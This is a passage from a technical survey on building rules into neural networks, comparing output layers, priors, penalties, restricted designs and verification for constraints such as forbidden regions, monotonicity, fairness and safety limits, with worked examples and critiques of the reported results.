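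### One output formula for each alternative

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, write a rule as a list of alternatives and give the network a separate output formula, or branch, for each. For the box, the alternatives are "at least 2.5" and "at most 1". With a raw output $z$, the formulas are

$$y_{\text{upper}} = 2.5 + g(z), \qquad y_{\text{lower}} = 1 - g(-z), \qquad g(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

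Since $g$ is always positive, neither formula can produce a forbidden output. A raw output of 0 becomes 3.19 on the upper branch and 0.31 on the lower.

The model also assigns a probability $q_k$ to each branch $k$, and training maximises

$$\sum_{k} q_k \big[\log p(y \mid k) + \log p(k) - \log q_k\big]$$

Here $p(y \mid k)$ measures how well branch $k$ explains a record, and $p(k)$ is the branch's prior probability. If $q_k$ can vary freely, the best $q_k$ is proportional to $p(k)\,p(y \mid k)$, which is Bayes' rule applied to the branches. Every branch with a positive $q_k$ contributes to the gradient, so the network can move probability to the branch that fits better, which a nearest-point projection can't do.

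Hoernle and colleagues tested MultiplexNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes that form 20 groups, such as trees. Their rule requires the network to give one group a very high probability. MultiplexNet satisfied it on every image, compared with 83.8% for a plain network and 85.8% for one trained with a DL2 penalty. It chose the right group for 85.4% of the images, slightly more than the plain network's 84.0%, and the right class for 74.4%, slightly less than the plain network's 75.0%. The rule doesn't require the high-probability group to be the correct one, so MultiplexNet gave a very high probability to a wrong group for the remaining 14.6% of images.

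Another test used no labels. Each example consisted of four images of handwritten digits, and the rule was that the first two digits add up to the two-digit number formed by the last two. There are 100 such combinations, and the network had to learn to identify the digits from this rule alone. It labelled 97.5% of new digits correctly, but this figure is for the five runs with the lowest validation loss, which the researchers selected because results depended heavily on the starting weights.

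Ten rules with two options each can produce 1,024 alternatives, and training evaluates every one. Pal and Li (2026) state in *DisjunctiveNet* that the alternatives must also be the same for every input, so a rule that applies only to some patients needs another method.

### Choosing a piece with a classifier

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles permitted sets that can change with the input and consist of several polyhedra, which are convex shapes with flat sides. A base network produces a raw output, and a classifier network estimates that output's distance from each polyhedron. A layer then moves the raw output to the nearest point of the polyhedron with the smallest estimated distance. It leaves already permitted outputs unchanged and never selects an empty polyhedron.

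The result is permitted no matter how bad the classifier is, as long as at least one polyhedron is non-empty at every input. In the forbidden box example, a poor classifier might send a raw output of 1.2 to 2.5 instead of 1, which would be a worse prediction but still permitted. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that a poor classifier, or the abrupt switch between pieces, could hurt performance. They say they found such cases to be rare and leave a fuller study to future work.

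Their experiments used a double integrator, a textbook system in which a controller sets the acceleration of an object moving along a line. In the first experiment, the safe combinations of position and velocity formed two polyhedra. The controller had to keep the object's state inside them while imitating a simple formula that sometimes moves it outside. The base network had a single hidden layer of three units.

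A plain network imitated the formula almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but its trajectories left the safe set from many starting points. Repairing that network with an earlier method by the same researchers made it safe but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet was safe without repair and had a loss of 0.3. Some loss is unavoidable because a safe controller has to deviate from an unsafe formula, but the paper doesn't give the lowest loss a safe controller could achieve.

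In the second experiment, a ReLU network defined the safe set by scoring combinations of state and action. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its safe set is a union of polyhedra. Even with 64 hidden units, the union contained between 5,325 and 13,251 polyhedra. Chung and Kousik ran the controller for ten steps from 3,000 starting points. With the two safe sets they had verified, it never broke a safety limit. With an unverified one, 20 of the 3,000 runs (0.667%) did, and in 0.167% of runs the layer found no action that would stay in the set. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the safe set, and the system needs a backup if the set includes states from which every action leads out.

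Chung and Kousik describe ShardNet as the first architecture that can train under hard constraints made of several convex pieces, but MultiplexNet had already done this for rules that are the same at every input. Pal and Li also credit a 2025 method by Stoian and Giunchiglia with handling rules that depend on the input. That method adjusts one output at a time in a fixed order. ShardNet solves an optimization problem for each correction. Its developers call this a bottleneck but report no running times.

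### If-then rules as a linear program

Pal and Li's DisjunctiveNet enforces rules of the form "if the input is in this region, the output must be in one of these polyhedra". It finds the nearest permitted output without a classifier by turning the choice between pieces into a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software solves quickly.

Suppose that outputs must lie between 0 and 4 and that the box from 1 to 2.5 is forbidden. The obvious way to get a convex problem is to fill in the gap, but this would permit everything from 0 to 4. Pal and Li avoid this by including the distance $\eta$ from the raw output $\hat{y}$ before they fill in the gap. Each piece $j$ gets its own copy of the output and the distance, plus a weight $\lambda_j$:

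$$\min\; \eta_1 + \eta_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1, \quad 0 \le y_1 \le \lambda_1, \quad 2.5\lambda_2 \le y_2 \le 4\lambda_2, \quad \eta_j \ge |y_j - \lambda_j \hat{y}|$$

The weights can't be negative, and the final output is $y_1 + y_2$. If the raw output is 1.5, putting all the weight on the lower piece gives an output of 1, at a distance of 0.5. Putting it all on the upper piece gives 2.5, at a distance of 1, and any mixture falls in between. The program therefore returns 1, which is permitted.

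If the raw output is 1.75, both edges are 0.75 away, and every mixture of them has the same objective value. Half of each gives $0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75$, which lies in the middle of the box. So Pal and Li's guarantee applies only when the solver returns a corner of the feasible set, where all the weight is on one piece. The simplex algorithm always does this, but some other solvers need a final step to do it.

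When several rules apply at once, the exact version lists every combination of their options, so the program can double in size with each two-option rule. Treating each rule separately takes less computation but loses the guarantee.

Pal and Li first tested the method on simulated cooling equipment, with seven rules such as "if it is hot, run the chiller at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more". The exact version satisfied every rule, even under conditions hotter and more humid than in training. It took 28.62 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 25.03 for the faster version and less than a thousandth of a millisecond for a plain network. In an artificial stress test with ten rules active, the exact version took 0.92 seconds.

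DisjunctiveNet's predictions were also more accurate than the plain network's, but much of the improvement may come from extra training. With 500 training examples, the settings in the appendix amount to 10 updates for the plain network and another 500 for the network with the layer.

The other test was to identify eight types of blood cell from the activity of 1,838 genes. Under the rules, if a marker gene is active enough, the model must assign a high probability to at least one of the cell types associated with that gene. F1 here is the average over the eight types.

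| Training cells | F1, plain network | F1, DisjunctiveNet | Rules satisfied, plain | Rules satisfied, penalty | Rules satisfied, DisjunctiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.232 | 0.326 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 90.8% |
| 117 | 0.559 | 0.584 | 48.7% | 61.1% | 94.8% |
| 469 | 0.709 | 0.666 | 74.2% | 77.8% | 88.2% |

The rules seem to help when there are few labelled cells and hurt when there are many, although each figure averages only three runs. The table, from the paper's appendix, conflicts with the main text, which gives DisjunctiveNet a score of 100%. The layer switches off for cells where the active rules contradict each other, and Pal and Li say they left those cells out of the count, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

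### Rules that link labels

Some classifiers score each label from 0 to 1 and predict every label that scores above 0.5, so one input can have several labels. A typical rule is that an X-ray showing the stomach also shows the gastrointestinal system. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, enforce this rule with a layer that raises the score for "gastrointestinal system" to at least the score for "stomach", so the classifier can't predict "stomach" alone, whatever the threshold.

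Their layer also accepts rules with "and" and "not". It scores "not A" as one minus the score of A, scores "A and B" as the smaller of the two, and raises the conclusion to at least the score of the condition. Take three labels: abdomen, upper abdomen and lower abdomen. Either part implies the abdomen, and an abdomen without its upper part implies the lower part. Suppose the raw scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, so that the network predicts an abdomen with neither part. The layer computes

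$$\text{abdomen} = \max(0.6,\, 0.2,\, 0.3) = 0.6, \qquad \text{lower} = \max\big(0.3,\, \min(0.6,\, 1 - 0.2)\big) = 0.6$$

and leaves the upper abdomen at 0.2. (The full formula for "lower" has one more term, which makes no difference here.) The output is now "abdomen, lower abdomen", which obeys all three rules. The permitted scores for the last rule aren't a convex set, but the layer doesn't jump, because it always makes the same kind of correction. It raises the conclusion and never lowers the condition.

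Training this layer with the standard loss can lower the scores of correct labels. Suppose the image shows the upper abdomen and not the lower. The score of 0.6 for "lower" is too high, but it came from the score for "abdomen", so the standard loss lowers the score for "abdomen" even though that label is correct. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a score passes from condition to conclusion only when the true labels satisfy the condition. In this example, training then raises the scores for both "abdomen" and "upper abdomen". They report better results than earlier methods on 20 benchmarks with hierarchies of labels and 16 with more general rules.

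A layer that only adds labels can't enforce "never both", because predicting every label at once satisfies all the rules it accepts. The rules also must not make labels depend on each other in a loop that includes a "not". For example, "if not A then B" and "if not B then A" have two smallest solutions, A alone and B alone, and the layer would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Curved constraints

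Many physical laws are equations with squares, products or exponentials, so the permitted outputs form a curved line or surface. *ENFORCE* (2025), mentioned earlier for its examples of simple output layers, moves a prediction onto such a surface in repeated steps. For an equation $c(y) = 0$, each step replaces the surface with a flat approximation and goes to the nearest point on it:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} c(y_k)$$

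The matrix $J$ holds the slopes of $c$ at the current point. Suppose the outputs must lie on a circle of radius 1, so that $c(y) = y_1^2 + y_2^2 - 1$, and the raw output is $(2, 0)$. In four steps, the first coordinate goes from 2 to 1.25, 1.025, 1.0003 and 1.00000005. The violation shrinks from 3 to about 0.0000001, but in exact arithmetic it would never reach zero.

A correction can also make a prediction worse. If the raw output is $(0.1, 0)$ and the true answer is $(-1, 0)$, moving to the nearest point of the circle, $(1, 0)$, raises the error from 1.1 to 2. At the centre, every point of the circle is equally near, all the slopes are zero, and the formula fails. *ENFORCE* limits such problems by applying the correction during training only when it reduces the loss, and by penalizing large corrections.

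Its test uses 100 training points to fit two oscillating outputs linked by one equation. The largest violation was below 0.0001% of the range of values, compared with 17% for a plain network and 8% for one trained with a penalty. The correction added 6 milliseconds per 1,000 predictions, though the computation grows with the cube of the number of equations. The method doesn't handle inequalities.

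HardNet++, from a group that includes Min and Azizan, handles both equations and inequalities. It adds a damping number $\delta$ to the formula:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top (J J^\top + \delta I)^{-1} r(y_k)$$

Here $r$ contains the amount by which each constraint fails, with zero for those that hold. Damping prevents very long steps. From $(0.1, 0)$, the first undamped step would go to $(5.05, 0)$, while a step with $\delta = 0.3$ goes to $(0.68, 0)$. Damping also allows slight movement against constraints that already hold. Without this movement, the steps can get stuck on a curved boundary.

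The group proves that the total squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step if the constraints do not change too fast, $\delta$ exceeds half of a number $L$ that measures how sharply the violation curves, and the violation is never flat where it is positive. This guarantees that the violation converges to zero in the limit, but not that it reaches zero after any particular number of steps.

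A rule with a forbidden middle range can't meet the last condition everywhere. The violation is zero at both edges of the range and positive in between, so any smooth formula for it has a peak somewhere inside, where the slope is zero. An iteration that starts exactly at that peak will not move if no other constraint applies.

The group tested planning ten steps of a steered vehicle's path around an oval obstacle, a problem with 30 equations and 50 inequalities. They ran 500 rounds of correction per plan and tried 100 starting positions. Excess cost is measured against a conventional solver.

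| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle limit | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ found much better paths, but DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this test, because the equations of motion subtract each position from the next. This makes $L$ at least 2, so the theorem requires $\delta$ to be above 1, but the test used 0.3. The paper gives no running time.

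KKT-Hardnet, described by Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, instead writes down the conditions that the nearest permitted point must satisfy and solves them with Newton's method. To turn inequalities into equations, it gives each one a slack $s$, the room left before the limit, and a multiplier $\mu$, the force with which the limit pushes back. At the nearest point neither is negative and at least one is zero, which a single equation expresses:

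$$\mu + s - \sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2} = 0$$

On a curved surface, points other than the nearest one can satisfy the same conditions. For the circle and the raw output $(2, 0)$, the conditions hold at both the nearest point, $(1, 0)$, and the farthest, $(-1, 0)$. Iftakher and colleagues therefore guarantee that the final output is permitted, but not that it is the nearest permitted point.

In the first example, two outputs had to satisfy a cubic equation. After up to 30 Newton steps, the average violation on validation data was 0.000000035, compared with 0.124 for a network trained with a penalty and 9.13 for a plain network. The predictions were still poor, with a typical error of about 8.7 for outputs of up to 69, compared with 11.1 for the plain network.

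In this example and in the *ENFORCE* test, simple algebra gives the exact value of one output from the other. A network could predict one output and compute the other, which would need no iteration and violate the constraint only by rounding error. *ENFORCE* argues that this approach can reduce accuracy, but neither test includes it as a comparison.

### What "satisfied to a tolerance" leaves open

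A tolerance is the largest violation an iterative method can stop with. It refers to the size of a violation, whereas the epsilon of Yang and colleagues refers to its probability. The *ENFORCE* test sets a tolerance of 0.000001 on the average violation over a batch, so in a batch of 1,000 predictions, one could violate the constraint by 0.001 if the others satisfied it exactly.

The measured violation also depends on how the rule is written. Dividing both sides of an equation by 1,000 makes the violation 1,000 times smaller without changing any prediction. The error in the output can also be larger than the violation. If the rule is $(y - 1)^2 = 0$, an output of 1.001 is off by 0.001 but violates the rule by only 0.000001.

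For an inequality, as with Πnet, tightening the limit by more than the tolerance keeps small errors within the original limit, but an equation can't be tightened this way. A tiny error may not matter if a person reads the prediction once, but Iftakher and colleagues warn that errors can build up when engineers chain models together, as in a simulation of a chemical plant.

A method that runs a fixed number of steps can also stop before it reaches its tolerance. The remaining violation is easy to compute, so a run-time check can catch this.

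## Which kinds of knowledge can each approach express?

Experts also know rules that don't determine which outputs are wrong for a given person. A doctor may be sure that the need for treatment never falls as lactate rises, and an employer may want to hire the same share of two groups of applicants. A single prediction isn't enough to check whether a model obeys either rule. A method can enforce a rule only if it evaluates enough of the model's behaviour to check it.

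### How surveys divide the field

Most surveys sort methods by how the knowledge is written down or by where it enters the model. Von Rueden and colleagues sort by both, and also by who holds the knowledge. In their scheme, the lactate rule is expert knowledge written as a logic rule. An output-constrained prior adds a term to the training objective, so the rule enters through the learning algorithm. Their category of algebraic equations includes both the speed limit $v \le c$ and the rule that water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as water above it. A layer that caps each output can enforce the speed limit, which applies to each prediction separately, but not the density rule, which compares predictions at two depths. A rule's category is therefore not enough to determine which method will work. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) summarises this taxonomy in its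 review of earlier work.

*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) sorts methods by the logic needed to state a rule, and records whether each method guarantees that the rule holds. At the simplest of its four levels, one label implies or excludes another, as in "every shark is a fish". The second level allows several conditions joined by "and", which covers the lactate rule. The forbidden box needs arithmetic and "or", so it belongs at the third level. The fourth adds "there exists". The survey doesn't cover Bayesian priors, but an output-constrained prior would belong with the loss-based methods, which Giunchiglia and colleagues say "obviously cannot guarantee" that a rule is satisfied. A third-level formula may mention one data point or two, so this scheme also groups the speed limit with the density rule.

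Min and Azizan's comparison table puts all soft methods in one row, marked as accepting any constraint and guaranteeing none. An output-constrained prior would belong in that row. The other rows cover hard constraints on the output at one input. No column covers uncertainty, which is the main reason to use a Bayesian network, and Marsh and colleagues observe that soft and hard methods both tend to leave it out. Parts of the table are also out of date. HardNet accepts no more linear rules than there are outputs, but *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accepts any number and lets them vary with the input. HardNet++ extends the approach to curved constraints.

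Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, divides priors for Bayesian networks into beliefs about weights and beliefs about functions. Output-constrained priors are in the second group, and Fortuin remarks that they end up looking like extra likelihood terms, as if the rule were additional data. *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks* (2022) also treats them as beliefs about functions, and notes that weight priors rarely carry general knowledge beyond sparsity, the belief that most weights are near zero. Fortuin's review is about priors and doesn't compare them with output layers or verification. It includes a belief that no forbidden region can express, namely that the function should not be much more complex than, for example, a linear one.

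*Integration between constrained optimization and deep networks* (Bizzarri, Fraccaroli and colleagues, 2024) covers limits on the network itself, such as its memory use, and limits on its outputs. For output rules, it describes Lagrange multipliers and semantic loss but not priors or projection layers. It also reports a four-way split that Talbi proposed in 2021 for optimization algorithms, which fits well with the methods described so far. An algorithm can reject a bad candidate, as rejection sampling does; penalise it, as a penalty or an output-constrained prior does; repair it, as a projection layer does; or generate only good candidates, as a sigmoid does.

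Two surveys approach the subject from symbolic AI. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025) distinguishes methods that build rules into a network's structure, methods that turn rules into numerical inputs, and "guided learning", which penalises behaviour that breaks the rules or rewards behaviour that follows them. An output-constrained prior is a form of guided learning. Cappart, Guns and colleagues (2025) review links between machine learning and constraint programming, in which software searches for values that satisfy every stated rule. Neither survey classifies rules by whether they concern one input or many.

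### A test for forbidden regions

A rule can be expressed as a forbidden region only if, given any two models that satisfy it, a third model that copies the first at some inputs and the second at the rest also satisfies it. A forbidden region always passes this test because it restricts the output at each input separately, and the third model's output at each input comes from a model that satisfies the rule.

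The density rule fails because combining two models that obey it can produce one that breaks it. The lines $y = x$ and $y = x + 10$ both rise, but a model that follows the upper line below zero and the lower line from zero onwards drops from 10 to 0. Requiring equal hiring rates across racial groups fails in the same way. A model that hires everybody and a model that hires nobody both meet the requirement, but using the first for one group and the second for the other gives rates of 100% and 0%. This combination also breaks the rule "ignore the applicant's race", since neither original model uses race but the combined model depends only on race.

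A monotonicity rule can be local and still fail the test, as "Between 2 and 4 mmol/L, the treatment score must not fall as lactate rises" does. Locality therefore isn't the main difference between output constraints and rules about monotonicity or smoothness, although Yang and colleagues separate them because an output constraint can apply to a local region of inputs.

### Rules about one input

A forbidden region can express a limit on the range of outputs at given inputs, as in the lactate rule. It can also express a relation among several outputs at one input. For example, if a network answers "shark?" and "fish?" for each image, the rule that every shark is a fish forbids answering "yes" to "shark?" and "no" to "fish?" for any image.

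An order among outputs is another relation of this kind. Suppose a model's low, middle and high estimates of a patient's blood pressure are 60, 80 and 74. The nearest list in the right order is 60, 77 and 77. Bekele and D'Oria point to isotonic regression, a classical method that computes such corrections. The ordering requirement resembles monotonicity, but it compares three outputs for one patient, so a projection layer can guarantee it.

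The number of combinations becomes an obstacle when there are many outputs, since even twenty yes-or-no labels have more than a million. *Casper* (2026) describes a trade-off between guarantees and scale in earlier methods. Semantic probabilistic layers compile the rules into a circuit and use it to rescale the network's predictions for every input. CCN+ replaces each output that has $h$ possible values with $h$ yes-or-no indicators, so a sudoku grid would need 729 of them. *Casper* introduces a projection-based layer meant to keep the guarantees and remain practical on large problems.

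### Comparing two inputs

Monotonicity in one input means that

$$f(x) \le f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x \le x'$$

A network's structure can guarantee that its output never falls as an input rises. If no weight is negative and no unit's response falls as its own input rises, raising an input to the network can't lower any unit's response, so it can't lower the output. For a rule about lactate alone, the other measurements can have first-layer weights of any sign, as long as lactate's first-layer weights and all weights in later layers are nonnegative. As with a sigmoid, the guarantee holds for every input, regardless of training.

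Forbidding negative weights can exclude functions that obey the rule. With ordinary ReLU units, the curve can then only bend upwards, so the network can't represent a drug effect that rises up to a dose of 1 and then levels off. Adding units that compute $\min(z, 0)$ solves this, since the required curve is $1 + \min(x - 1, 0)$. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) cites designs for monotone networks, including one that aims for universal approximation without bounded units.

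Monotonicity also makes some forbidden regions easier to check. If the probability of treatment never falls as lactate rises or bicarbonate falls, and it is 0.6 at the two cut-offs, then it is at least 0.6 for every patient in the constrained region with the same values for the other six measurements.

Limited sensitivity, or Lipschitz continuity, means that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

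*ENFORCE* mentions a Lipschitz bound among the properties that a network's design can guarantee. Each layer stretches distances by at most some factor and ReLU units never stretch them, so the product of the layers' factors is a valid $L$, though it may be larger than necessary. For example, the two-unit network from the section on verification computes $|x| - 0.5$, for which the smallest valid $L$ is 1. Each of its two layers stretches distances by up to $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2.

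A limit on sensitivity can express the idea that similar people deserve similar treatment. With an $L$ of 0.5, two loan applicants at a distance of 0.1 get approval probabilities within 0.05 of each other. Someone has to define the distance between two people, which may be the most contested part of the rule. Similar applicants can also get different decisions, since a lender who approves only those above 0.5 would accept an applicant at 0.52 and refuse one at 0.48.

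Some rules relate an input to only a few others. Giunchiglia and colleagues give an example from language processing: if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Minervini and Riedel (2018) built a loss around a search for sentence pairs on which a model breaks such rules. Averaging the predictions for the two orders would guarantee this symmetry. For example, predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 would both become 0.6. Averaging can't guarantee monotonicity in this way, because monotonicity relates each input to infinitely many others.

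A verifier can check a rule that compares two inputs by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. For the clinical model, it would search over 16 measurements instead of 8, looking for two patients who differ only in lactate and whose treatment scores are in the wrong order. A Gaussian-process kernel is a function of two inputs, so it can easily express smoothness, which an output-constrained prior can't. Yang's group could have scored sampled pairs of inputs the same way as single sampled inputs, but their definition of the prior doesn't include pairs.

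Comparisons can also involve the true labels. Bizzarri and colleagues describe work by Sangalli and others (2021) on medical images, where missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. The constraint requires the score of each diseased case to exceed the score of every healthy one by a margin $\delta$:

$$f(x_{\text{diseased}}) \ge f(x_{\text{healthy}}) + \delta$$

One possible rule is that a classifier must score every diseased case above every healthy one. With 100 diseased and 10,000 healthy cases, this rule requires a million comparisons. Sangalli et al. trained with it as a constraint, using an augmented Lagrangian, and improved on the baselines in most of their experiments. No output layer could enforce the rule on new patients, because it would need their true diagnoses.

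### Averages over a population

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require

$$p(Y = 1 \mid A = 1) = p(Y = 1 \mid A = 0)$$

where $Y = 1$ means that the model selects a person and $A$ is the person's group. No single decision breaks this rule, so a projection layer has nothing to correct. Other rules about averages concern error rates. Bizzarri and colleagues describe WOODS, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which limits the share of familiar inputs that the model wrongly flags and also the share that it misclassifies.

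Some rules apply to an average, such as a rule about selection rates, while others apply to each individual. The two are easy to confuse because training usually averages the penalties for an individual rule, which can hide a serious violation for one person. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) argues for treating individual rules as separate constraints, one for each data point.

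Sam and colleagues encode equal selection rates in a prior by using the squared difference between the two groups' selection rates as the rule loss. They write this loss as a function of one input, but calculating a group's rate requires data on many people. The task was to predict employment in 2018 data from Alabama, with Black and white people as the two groups. Networks drawn from the ordinary prior had an average loss of 0.0173, compared with 0.0119 for the fitted prior. These losses correspond to typical gaps of about 13 and 11 percentage points, and the difference is within the reported error. They also plot accuracy against fairness for individual networks after training, and report fairer networks with no loss of accuracy.

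An employer can equalise the rates exactly on a known list of applicants, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off, but this doesn't guarantee equal rates among later applicants. If the rates match at 50% in random samples of 1,000 people per group, the true rates could still differ by about 4 percentage points.

### The hiring example

According to Yang and colleagues, an output-constrained prior can enforce demographic parity. In their simulation, each applicant has a group and a skill level from 0 to 1. The historical data are biased because members of the protected group needed a skill of at least 0.8 to be hired, while everyone else needed only 0.2. If skill is uniformly distributed in both groups, those cut-offs select 20% of the protected group and 80% of the others.

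The constraint that they gave the network is a different rule. It says that the probability of hiring equals skill:

$$p(Y = 1 \mid x) = \text{skill}(x)$$

Each group's expected hiring rate is then its average skill, so the rates match only if the averages do. If the employer hires everyone whose probability is above one half, the rates match only if the same share of each group has a skill above one half. Both conditions hold if the groups have the same distribution of skill. The table shows what can happen when the distributions differ, with the protected group first in each pair of rates.

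| Skill in the protected group | Skill among the others | Hiring at random with the stated probability | Hiring everyone above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | Even from 0 to 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Even from 0 to 0.8 | Even from 0.2 to 1 | 40% and 60% | 37.5% and 62.5% |
| 40% at 0.65, 60% at 0.4 | 60% at 0.6, 40% at 0.35 | 50% and 50% | 40% and 60% |

Equal rates don't imply the skill rule either. An employer could hire half of each group by lottery.

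The skill rule ensures that equally skilled applicants get the same probability whatever their group, which is a defensible aim. But it does so by fixing the answer for every applicant, so the network has nothing left to learn from the hiring records. The recidivism rule in the COMPAS experiment has the same structure. An expert can turn any relational rule into a pointwise one by choosing one function that obeys it and requiring the network to copy that function, but someone who already knows the right function has little need for a network.

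### Reliance on a feature

For the digits with a misleading patch, Sam and colleagues turned "ignore the background" into a penalty on gradients:

$$\phi(h, x) = \|\nabla_{\text{background}}\, h(x)\|^2$$

The gradient measures how much the output changes when a background pixel changes slightly. The penalty is zero if small changes have no effect at the images where it is computed, but larger changes may still affect the output. For example, a network might code group membership $r$ as 0 or 1 and compute $\mathrm{sigmoid}(20(r - 0.5))$. Its output is almost exactly 0 for one group and 1 for the other, yet the squared gradient is less than a millionth for both. For a feature with only a few values, a better penalty compares the outputs at those values.

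Removing a feature from the inputs guarantees that the network can't use it directly, but other inputs may carry the same information. When Yang and colleagues removed race from the COMPAS data, the ordinary network still rated 30.9% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 12.3% of other defendants. Forbidding the use of race is therefore a different rule from forbidding different rates by race, and an expert has to specify which one they mean.

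### Behaviour over time

The rule "the car must never hit the obstacle" applies to a whole sequence of decisions. A model of how the car moves can turn this rule into a forbidden region for each decision.

The car from the discussion of run-time checks can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so it is safe as long as its distance $d$ from the obstacle satisfies $d \ge v^2/10$. The states that satisfy this condition form an invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some action keeps the car in it. The controller must always choose such an action. For example, if the car is 41 metres away at 20 metres per second and the controller acts every tenth of a second, coasting is forbidden because it would leave the car 39 metres away at a speed that needs 40 metres to stop. The car must brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared or harder.

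A projection layer can now guarantee the rule if the model of the car is accurate. On ice that allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it could crash even if the controller satisfied every check.

Stability, the requirement that a system settles at a target, can take a similar form. An engineer picks or learns a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and requires it to shrink at a minimum rate:

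$$\nabla V(x)^\top f(x) \le -\alpha V(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the velocity that the network predicts at state $x$. At any state, the rule is one linear inequality on the output, so the projection formula for a single linear rule applies. For example, if $V(x) = x^2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $x = 2$, the rule requires $4f(x) \le -4$, so the layer would change a predicted velocity of −0.5 to −1. Min and Azizan credit Kolter and Manek with an early method of this kind.

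*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses HardNet to enforce an inequality of this type. It reports that the gradient of $V$ must not vanish except at the target, because wherever it vanishes, the left side is zero and no output can satisfy the inequality. It also reports that the guarantee holds for the learned model of the system, which closely approximates the true system.

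The pendulum rule of Sam and colleagues needs no conversion, because their network takes the current state and predicts the next one. "Friction never adds energy" therefore forbids every pair in which the second state has more energy than the first. If each step obeys the rule, energy can't rise over any number of steps. Sam and colleagues say the method of Yang's group doesn't apply easily to most of their four tasks. By this reading, the method could express the pendulum and clinical rules, but not equal selection rates or the image background.

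### Conditions with no formula

The rule "if a pedestrian is in the image, brake" defines a forbidden region, since one image and one decision are enough to show a violation. But nobody can write the set of images that contain a pedestrian as inequalities on pixels. Without such a formula, a prior can't sample the constrained inputs, a verifier can't search them, and a layer can't detect when to enforce the rule.

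The usual solution is to train a network to detect whether the condition holds. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe DeepProbLog, which treats a network's outputs as uncertain facts that logical rules can use, and a method by Li and Srikumar that attaches rules to units with a known meaning. The rule then becomes "if the detector detects a pedestrian, brake", a relation among outputs at one input, which a layer can guarantee. The car may still fail to brake for pedestrians the detector misses. Training the detector and the braking output together also lets the network satisfy the rule by detecting fewer pedestrians, the shortcut described earlier. Freezing the detector first prevents that.

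The lactate rule similarly replaces a judgement with a formula. The doctor wants to say "treat patients in shock", but no single formula defines shock, so the rule uses two cut-offs as a proxy.

### Which approach suits which knowledge?

In the table below, "guaranteed" under formal verification means that a verifier can prove that a particular trained network obeys the rule, provided that the network does obey it and the verifier reaches an answer. For population averages, the proof also needs a stated distribution of people. The row on behaviour over time assumes that the rule has already been converted into one about single steps, using a model of the system. The last row assumes that there is no detector. "Restricted design" covers monotone, Lipschitz and stable networks, and networks that never receive a given feature.

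| Kind of knowledge | Output-constrained prior | Penalty, or prior built from a loss | Output layer | Restricted design | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output range at given inputs | Encouraged | Encouraged | Guaranteed | Not expressible | Guaranteed |
| Relation among outputs at one input | Encouraged | Encouraged | Guaranteed | Not expressible | Guaranteed |
| Comparison of two inputs | Not expressible | Encouraged | Not expressible | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
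| Average over a population | Not expressible | Encouraged | Not expressible | Not expressible | Guaranteed |
| Reliance on a feature | Not expressible | Encouraged | Not expressible | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Behaviour over time | Encouraged | Encouraged | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Condition with no formula | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible | Not expressible |

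## What happens when the rule is wrong or clashes with the data?

Experts write two kinds of rule that have the same form once encoded. Some are beliefs about how the world works, such as "energy is conserved". Others are demands on how a model should act, such as "do not refuse young borrowers for high credit use". If measurements contradict a belief, an engineer has some reason to doubt it, although a faulty sensor may be the more likely explanation. Records of lenders refusing young borrowers for high credit use are no reason to drop the demand, because it is meant to change that behaviour.

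Yang and colleagues put both kinds of rule into the same prior, and Bayes' rule treats everything in a prior as a belief. In their hiring simulation, the network followed the fairness rule despite biased records. They attribute this to the small dataset. By the same reasoning, a larger set of equally biased records would pull the network towards the bias, even though collecting more data should not make a hiring model less fair.

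An ordinary penalty behaves better here if the software averages both the loss and the penalty. With a fixed weight, the rule's influence then grows in proportion to the number of records, so adding records alone never lets the data outweigh the rule.

It also helps to apply a demand to the decision rather than to the forecast. The credit rule forced predictions of "no financial distress", so a lender who also used those predictions to set aside money for bad loans would set aside too little. The lender could instead train the forecast without the rule and apply the rule when approving loans.

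The lactate rule combines a belief that treatment helps these patients with a demand to recommend it. Testing the belief requires data on outcomes, preferably from a trial, because the presence of untreated patients in the hospital records is not evidence that treatment would have failed.

### How many records outvote a rule?

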